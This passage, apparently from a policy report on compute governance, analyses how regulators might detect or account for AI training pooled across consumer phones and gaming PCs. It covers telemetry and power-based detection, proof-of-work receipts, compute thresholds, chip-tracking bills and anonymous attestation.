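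A statistical test wouldn't solve the problem either. Basu compared matrices by kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Evenly distributed random numbers scored 1.79 and simulated model weights scored 3.33, so a simple test can tell them apart. But random numbers drawn from a bell curve scored 2.97 and took the miner almost no extra work. A stricter test might catch these, but only until miners adjusted their random numbers again.

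For a regulator limiting training, useless work is a smaller problem than disguised training. Multiplying random matrices uses up a chip's time just as inference does, so it can count towards the total. But a miner could instead choose the matrices of a training run, collect valid proofs while training a model, and declare all of the work as mining or inference. Bitcoin's hashes are better evidence that a chip wasn't training, because nobody can train a model with them, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using proof of work to verify declared cryptocurrency mining. Pearl miners could provide similar evidence by revealing the random seed behind their matrices, so that the regulator could generate the same numbers and confirm that no model was involved.

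An accurate label can also be misleading. In INTELLECT-2, most of the computation went into generating text, and the operators of the machines that did it could truthfully have declared it as inference. Petrie and colleagues raise the related problem that an operator could smuggle compute into a run through inputs declared as training data. To prevent both, generated text would have to keep its receipts attached. If a later run trained on that text, the regulator could then add the compute used to generate it to that run's total.

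### Recognising training from outside

A regulator that doubts a label can look for physical signs of what a chip is doing. This works well in data centres when operators don't try to hide what they are running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguises that were hardest to detect.

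Those readings come from the chip itself. Gargiulo (2026) instead used an external probe to measure an H200's power draw ten million times a second in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training using only a power meter for the whole building. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange data about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, and the method tracks this drift. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most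 effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of recording still revealed at least 87% of the runs. In small tests, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. The power data were simulated, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a real building.

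Each method loses something it depends on when applied to home devices. Rahman and Tajdari included three gaming cards, and their classifier recognised undisguised work on each card perfectly once it had examples from that card. It transferred poorly from one gaming card to another, so a regulator would need examples from every model. A more serious problem is that their method assumes hardware that stops the owner from altering the readings, and gaming cards lack such hardware. At their false-alarm rate of 3.06% across all chips, the classifier would also flag about 30,600 out of a million innocent devices.

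Gargiulo's method would require someone to fit a probe inside each PC. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs chips that pause at the same time and draw power through one meter. Phones in a low-communication run might exchange data only once every half hour or once a night, so their power use would have no common rhythm. They would also draw power from a million separate sockets, so no single meter would cover them all.

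Scher and Thiergart expect that even in a data centre, an operator could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% slower. They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the code while recording the power draw of approved work, then comparing later readings with this baseline. The review of a phone app could provide the same kind of baseline, but the later readings would still have to come from a sensor that the phone's owner can't tamper with.

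### The hours without a receipt

One million phones running at 1 TFLOP/s all year could perform

10^6 × 10^12 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP

To certify that less than 10^25 of this went into a hidden run, the regulator has to account for

1 − 10^25 ÷ (3.15 × 10^25) ≈ 68%

of the phones' capacity. That is 16.4 hours a day for the average phone. A project that kept every phone fully busy for eight hours a night would account for only a third of the capacity and leave 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, twice the limit.

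The result depends heavily on the number of phones and their speed:

| Phones | Rate per phone | Capacity in a year (FLOP) | Share to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 GFLOP/s | 7.3 × 10^23 | None |
| 1 million | 1 TFLOP/s | 3.15 × 10^25 | 68% |
| 1 million | 6 TFLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^26 | 95% |
| 10 million | 1 TFLOP/s | 3.15 × 10^26 | 97% |
| 100 million | 1 TFLOP/s | 3.15 × 10^27 | 99.7% |

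The first rate is the lower estimate from Tether's fine-tuning test, and 6 TFLOP/s is what a 40-TOPS phone might sustain at 16 bits. Better software could speed up the phones without visibly changing them, so a regulator can't safely rely on the first rate and has to assume the highest rate a determined operator could reach.

False receipts are a smaller worry than missing ones. If receipts cover 75% of the million phones' capacity, at 1 TFLOP/s each, about 9% of the declared compute could be false before the hidden total reached 10^25 FLOP. If all receipts are the same size, rechecking 32 at random and finding every one correct would rule out that much cheating with 95% confidence.

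Undeclared phones are a much bigger worry. The operator described earlier declared 600,000 phones and hid 400,000. At 1 TFLOP/s each, the hidden phones could do 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the operator could exceed the limit even if receipts covered every second on the declared phones. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from the scope of their data-centre design. Accounting can't detect it either, because the subtraction starts from a list of known devices.

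It is reasonable to assume that phones in ordinary use would compute only during the five hours or so a day that they sit fully charged on a charger. A million such phones would reach 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, and the regulator could certify them without receipts. But an operator could also keep phones plugged in on a rack all year, so the regulator would need some way to tell these from phones in ordinary use.

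### Can a phone prove that it was doing nothing?

The regulator could try to fill the phone's memory so that there is no room for a model. It would send the phone, for example, 8 gigabytes of random data and, at unpredictable moments, demand a hash of all of it, computed in an order that depends on a fresh challenge. The data has to be random because the phone could compress anything with a pattern. Sending it takes about five minutes at 200 megabits a second, and a million phones would need 8 petabytes.

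A dishonest owner could move the data to the phone's storage and use the memory for training. The deadline for the answer is meant to prevent this, because reading 8 gigabytes takes about a ninth of a second from memory at 70 gigabytes a second, but about four seconds from storage at 2 gigabytes a second. The deadline has the same weaknesses as SWATT's, since heat slows honest phones and a PC can answer for dishonest ones. A PC with 64 gigabytes of memory could store the data for nearly eight phones.

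Even if no one cheats, the check doesn't cover enough of the day. A phone with full memory can't run its owner's apps, so the regulator could use the method only while the phone is idle. According to Google's figures, a phone is on its charger for just under seven hours a day, or 28% of the time, while the million-phone example requires 68%. The operating system also needs some memory left free. If a hidden run could use one gigabyte of it on each phone, a model with 290 billion weights would need about 4,600 phones per copy instead of 770. This would make communication between phones much harder, but the memory check alone wouldn't make the run impossible.

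A more direct approach is to have the phone certify that it was idle. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could do this for a data-centre chip, even one that was switched off. An app could report how busy a phone's processor was, but its figures would come from an operating system that the owner may have altered. A phone's failure to answer doesn't show that it was idle either, because it may be off, out of range or training offline. Training doesn't need a constant connection, since the machines in INTELLECT-1 trained for 38 minutes at a time between exchanges.

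The regulator could instead keep the phone busy with harmless work, such as Bitcoin-style hashing, and collect proofs of it. At three watts for 16.4 hours, this would use 49 watt-hours a day, more than five times a typical phone's total daily use. Few owners would accept the heat and battery wear, and again a faster machine could supply the proofs while the phone did something else.

Power use is a more promising signal because computation can't avoid it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data centre operator can show that its chips are not training by cutting off their electricity. For the million phones to stay below 10^25 FLOP, each must do less than 2.7 × 10^16 a day. At 1 TFLOP/s and three watts, reaching that limit takes 23 watt-hours, well above the 9.3 watt-hours a typical phone uses. A regulator with trustworthy energy records could therefore, in principle, certify ordinary phones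 without receipts for individual jobs. But if a phone could match the H100's rated efficiency at 16 bits, it would need only 5.4 watt-hours, which is less than normal use. The regulator would therefore need a reliable upper limit on how efficiently phones can train.

A compute total based on energy use would also need someone to measure the energy. The phone's own battery gauge reports through software that the owner controls. A sealed charger with a meter would record only the charging done with it, and the owner could use another charger. The household meter is too coarse to isolate the phone's energy use.

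A gaming PC is easier to measure. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop PC's power readings with those from an ordinary smart plug. A 350-watt card running for eight hours uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours, which would show up clearly. A low reading would be good evidence that the card was idle, as long as the PC had no other power supply. A high reading could come from training or from someone playing a game.

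Network traffic is the remaining signal. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with connections between groups that can carry text but not training updates. They also warn that better distributed training methods could make such limits less effective. For phones, the difference in traffic is already small. The 36,000 documents in the sorting job come to about 144 megabytes, at four bytes per token. A phone training a model with one billion weights could send a full update, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in 500 megabytes. That is about the size of a hundred photos, and with encryption the internet provider couldn't tell the update from the photos. The phone could also switch to a mobile network, so the regulator would have to monitor both connections and everything else the household sends.

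The traffic is more noticeable where data from many phones converges. If a million phones each send 500 megabytes to one server over an eight-hour night, the server receives 500 terabytes at an average of 139 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a single link at the edge of a data centre. The operator could cut the rate below 7 gigabits a second by spreading each exchange over a week, or have the phones pass updates to each other so that no central server receives them all.

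## Deciding where rules should apply

A regulator that can't track how every phone's computing time is used can still decide who is responsible for the computation. This could be the device's owner, the company behind its operating system, the operator that pools devices, the publisher of the model's weights or the maker of the chip. Existing rules mostly make the model's developer responsible, and they apply once training reaches a fixed amount of compute.

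### What the thresholds cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has to evaluate the model's safety and have people try to make it misbehave. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above that threshold have to publish safety information and report incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Both laws count an operation performed on a phone the same as one performed in a data centre, but in practice the total used is the one the developer reports.

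Hardware rules written for computing clusters may not cover consumer devices with the same total speed. Executive Order 14110, in force in the US from October 2023 to January 2025, set up reporting for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, as Ansari describes. About 2.5 million phones rated at 40 TOPS would nominally reach that computing speed, but the rule would not apply to them because its network threshold is about 1,700 times the upload speed of a typical home connection.

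The strictest limits are in an international agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s are equivalent to about 48 high-end gaming cards or 790 top-end phones. If the registration limit applied only to machines in one place, a large gaming café could exceed it, while a million phones in separate homes would not. If it applied to any devices working on a shared job, many volunteer computing projects would have to register.

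| Rule | Limit | Status | Consumer devices | Limit on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | In force | Training on them counts | None after release |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP of training | In force | Training on them counts | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP of training; 10^20 operations a second per cluster | Revoked | Training counts, but home connections are too slow for the cluster rule | None |
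| Scher and others | 10^24 FLOP of training; 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | Proposed | Depends on what counts as a cluster | None, but registered clusters are monitored |

Ansari's *Beyond Training* treats the lack of limits on inference as a serious gap, because a model can make up for less training by working longer on each answer. In a hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The AI Act's preamble closes part of the gap by counting computation used to generate synthetic training data. The computation done by machines that wrote text for a run like INTELLECT-2 should therefore count towards the run's training total.

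A sensible limit on inference after release would be hard to set. Suppose a phone maker puts a model with two billion weights on a billion phones, and each phone processes 10,000 tokens a day. In a year, the phones would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's training threshold, even if they only summarised their owners' messages. A total like this mainly measures how popular a model is. Checking individual requests would reveal more about risk, but Ansari notes that it intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking training runs does.

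### How much pooled training weakens the thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued against compute thresholds in general in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Lawmakers can raise it, but developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so capable models fall below the higher threshold. By Ball's account, models with eight billion weights matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release.

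The models that run on consumer hardware support his argument. Training a model with 27 billion weights takes less than 10^25 FLOP unless the developer uses more than 62 trillion tokens, about four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Models of this size fit on a gaming card and trail the frontier by about a year or less. The EU's threshold therefore probably misses most of the models that people can run at home, though the European Commission can designate individual models below it. Ball accepts that a threshold can pick out the few largest developers, and Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen, a role in which they are much easier to defend.

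Ball also expected decentralised training to weaken thresholds, because a developer could divide a run among several data centres and stay below the limit at each. He thought training on millions of personal devices was conceivable but unlikely.

The researchers quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* were less worried. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who split up their work. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. According to the article, the growing use of reinforcement learning, which needs less communication,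 could change this.

Erdil's argument has held up less well than Heim and Pilz's, because Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that hardware was a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. The largest active network it found was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Epoch AI thinks pooled training, even if it stays behind the frontier, limits which models a regulator can reach when enforcement relies on models being trained in large data centres.

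How much this matters depends on the threshold. The largest pooled run in Epoch AI's survey used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have to be about 170 times larger to reach California's threshold, but only 1.7 times larger to reach the 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and others. Growth may have slowed since that survey. The largest DiLoCo-type run Rahman knew of in spring 2026, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

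A regulator also needs to know whether anyone is in charge of a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" if a central body coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" if a community contributes machines without one. A regulator can order a central body to stop, but no single party could shut down a fully decentralised run. As of mid-2025, all training protocols still relied on some central server or organisation.

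Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, because pooled training changes how developers use chips without reducing the number they need. They also see benefits in pooled training, since collectively owned models could counter the power of a few large companies and people could contribute private data without handing it over. If pooled models stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences, governments may not need to intervene.

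### Five places to apply a rule

| Who answers | Evidence available | Who bears the burden | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Attestations and receipts | Every owner, including the many whom no AI rule concerns | Other apps, unlisted devices, most NPU activity |
| Operating-system vendor | App installations, permissions, security status | A few vendors and many app developers | Most PC software, apps from outside the store, the vendor's own projects |
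| Operator of a pool | Job records, payments, code, server traffic | One company per pool | Unregistered or foreign operators, networks without an operator |
| Publisher of weights | The model, training records, safety tests | Model developers | Copies already downloaded, fine-tuned versions |
| Chip maker | Sales records, serial numbers, sometimes location | A few firms and their customers | Use after sale, older chips, chips from other makers |

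An app needs the operating system's cooperation to compute for hours with the screen off, so Google and Apple could require developers to declare apps that lend phones to other people's jobs. They could then report how many phones have each app installed, which is evidence the phones themselves can't supply. If an operator ran a million phones but declared only 600,000, these counts would reveal the missing 400,000 without disclosing anything about an individual phone.

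The count would leave out apps that people install from outside the official store. It would also be of little use on PCs, whose owners can install software from anywhere, and PC gaming cards make up nearly half of consumers' effective capacity. A vendor could also pool devices itself through a system update, and the regulator would then be relying on the vendor to report its own activity.

The operator seems best placed to carry the main duty. It knows which device received each task and who ordered the work, and companies such as Salad and Acurast already need some of these records to pay device owners. A regulator could examine one company's code and accounts instead of visiting a million homes. The regulator could then test the company's records with receipts and random rechecks, and use the vendor's installation count to look for phones missing from them.

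The registration threshold for operators should depend on computing power, not the number of devices. A phone running eight hours a night at 1 TFLOP/s performs about 10^19 FLOP a year, so about 95,000 phones could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. If a high-end gaming card achieves 130 TFLOP/s, roughly 40% of its 16-bit peak, about 730 cards running the same hours could do so. A threshold of 10,000 devices would cover small phone projects but miss much more powerful networks of gaming PCs.

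Data-centre operators already face similar duties. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, advises them to find out who owns and uses the chips they host, because US export rules can make even a foreign data centre liable for restricted chips brought in by a tenant. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a Commerce Department rule effective 19 November 2026 also requires licences for some chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. A company that rents out strangers' gaming PCs would probably fall outside a rule written for data centres.

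A customer refused by one provider can still get around customer checks by spreading the work over others, as Ansari describes. An operator can also refuse to register, or work from a country that doesn't require registration.

A rule for publishers of model weights can address what a model is able to do, which device checks don't show. The publisher can test the model before release and has records of its training. But nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model for millions of users still takes specialised hardware, so regulators can still reach the companies that own it. A person running a small model on one gaming card doesn't need those companies' hardware.

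### The American bills on chip location

Chip makers know whom they sold to but usually can't see where a chip went next. Congress is close to changing this for some data-centre chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026, congressional leaders gave three export bills the last approval they needed to be added to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The final text had not yet appeared, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

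In June, Representative Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would let exporters use on-site audits, signed statements from a trusted company, or signals exchanged with a server at a known location. It would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or to cover chips inside the US or chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little, so the final version probably keeps these limits.

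The last exclusion matters because US export rules already restrict the fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined its scope by export-control numbers but let the Commerce Department narrow it to chips marketed for AI data centres. Leaving out gaming hardware also seems to have been a political choice. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, as saying that he would have no business interfering with chip sales if the chips were only for Xbox games.

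In March 2026, the chip makers' trade association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

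Nvidia then announced on 30 November that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This deployment is better evidence of feasibility than either side's earlier statements, but it doesn't show that the tool would work against an owner determined to fake a chip's identity or location.

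Using response times to locate devices would work poorly in homes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 kilometres of distance. A data-centre chip that answers in two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A gaming PC that takes 40 milliseconds over a home connection could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, which is often far enough to be in another country. Even an exact location would not show what the PC was computing.

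In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could give owners time to move chips, whereas nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which would give Commerce until about December 2027 to impose the first requirements if the bill passes in December 2026.

### Registries, memory limits, whistleblowers and inspections

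Rahman finds that developers could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters that each fall below the proposed registration limits. The finding concerns data-centre chips, not phones, and is extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman's ratings of possible countermeasures are one researcher's judgements, not test results.

| Measure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
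|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands. It is especially useful against pooled training, which needs more chips because spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power. But a registry of phones would need over a billion new entries a year, plus one for every second-hand sale. Requiring sellers to report bulk orders of gaming cards would be more practical and would not affect people who buy one for their own PC.

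Under Rahman's memory limit, a cluster below the 16-H100 limit on speed would still have to register if it held more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind built into data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s contain that much. Rahman elsewhere says that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which doesn't fit the 1,280-gigabyte limit. He estimates that adding the memory limit would make it about 50% more expensive to break a 10^25 FLOP rule undetected.

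Ordinary graphics memory doesn't count toward the memory limit, so the burden on others would be low, and no number of gaming cards or phones would reach that limit. A warehouse with more than about 48 high-end gaming cards could still exceed the limit on speed.

Whistleblower programmes work with chips already in use. Rahman expects them to be effective because a developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill then went to the House. A phone network needs fewer staff because the owners install the app themselves, but its engineers would still know what the phones were computing.

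Rahman cites a precedent for inspections, the nuclear treaty that let the US and Russia inspect each other's sites up to 18 times a year. Finding one site in a pooled training run could lead inspectors to the rest. A phone would reveal much less, since it may hold only a small piece of a job. Inspectors would also need the owner's consent or a court's permission to examine it. They would learn more by inspecting the operator's servers.

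### Should attestation be compulsory?

The argument for compulsory attestation is that under a voluntary scheme, an operator with something to hide could choose devices that don't attest. Most phones already have the necessary hardware, and many banking apps and some online games refuse devices that fail similar checks.

The duty to attest could apply to every device or only to those that join a registered pool. Applying it to every device would be badly disproportionate. About 320,000 phones working all year at 1 TFLOP/s could perform 10^25 FLOP. If all five billion phones had to attest, about 16,000 owners would have to comply for each phone used in such a run. The regulator still might not find the run, because current attestations don't show what the NPU computed.

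A universal rule would also make it harder for owners to control their own devices. People replace a phone's software to remove tracking, to study its security or to keep using the phone after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. They could lose that freedom, or access to services, if a phone had to prove that it ran approved software. A rule that required recent security updates would shut out many older phones whose owners can't easily afford a replacement.

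Alternative operating systems can still pass some checks. GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security and privacy, supports Android's hardware attestation, but it fails Play Integrity's stricter levels because Google hasn't certified it. The hardware attestation includes a fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system, so a regulator could approve GrapheneOS by adding its key's fingerprint to a list. This wouldn't help people who build their own system, or most people who run Linux on a PC.

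Without such a list, Google and Apple would decide which phones were acceptable. Both companies also develop AI models, so they would be supplying evidence for rules that apply to them and their competitors. A change in their policies, or a trade dispute, could make millions of phones fail verification at once.

Governments also have trouble trusting each other's manufacturers. Many phones sold in China have no Google services, and their attestations depend on keys held by Chinese companies. An American regulator may fear that the Chinese government could compel those companies to sign false attestations, and China has the same reason to distrust Apple and Google. Compulsory attestation is therefore better suited to domestic rules than to a treaty between rivals.

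A fairer rule would require large operators to use attestation where a device supports it, and to accept other devices but cap their credit and recheck more of their work. People who object could keep their phones and decline to lend them. This rule would do nothing about operators who don't register, but regulators could not reliably find them under a universal rule either.

### Anonymous attestation

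Cryptography can meet part of the privacy objection. In *direct anonymous attestation*, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004 and the TPM standard supports, a device proves that it is genuine without revealing which device it is:

1. An issuer, such as the chip maker, checks the device once and signs a credential for a secret number, *f*, inside its security chip. The issuer never learns *f*.
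2. For each attestation, the device disguises the credential with new random numbers. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential, tied to the verifier's challenge and the statement it is signing.
3. The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that a genuine device signed the statement but can't identify the device, even with the issuer's help.

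With complete anonymity, one phone could pose as thousands. To prevent this, the verifier can publish a label, such as the date, and require each device to calculate

pseudonym = *H*(label)^*f*

where *H* converts the label into a number in a system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from the pseudonym to *f*. A phone that attests twice under one label produces the same pseudonym both times, so the verifier can count it once. When the label changes, so does the pseudonym, and the verifier can't link the two.

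This also limits the damage from a stolen secret, because one stolen *f* supports only one pseudonym per label, whereas a leaked batch key could support 50,000 invented phones. If *f* becomes public, the verifier can calculate its pseudonym and block it, but a thief who keeps *f* private is harder to stop.

The verifier has to decide how long each pseudonym should last. If a phone sorts only 1,000 documents a night, the verifier would have to recheck about 26% of its work with a new pseudonym every night, about 4% with a weekly one, and about 1% with a monthly one. Longer periods reduce rechecking but let the verifier link more of the owner's nights together.

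Other information can still identify the owner. If the attestation includes the phone's model and software version, the owner may be the only person in the pool with that combination. The phone's internet address may identify the household unless another company relays the messages, and the times on its receipts may show when the owner is asleep.

Anonymity also makes penalties harder to enforce. A verifier that finds false results can reject them and block the pseudonym, but it can't fine an owner it can't identify, and the phone can return under a new pseudonym unless the scheme has another way to exclude it. Even with anonymity, the issuer decides which devices receive credentials, and an owner who installs unapproved software may fail the check.
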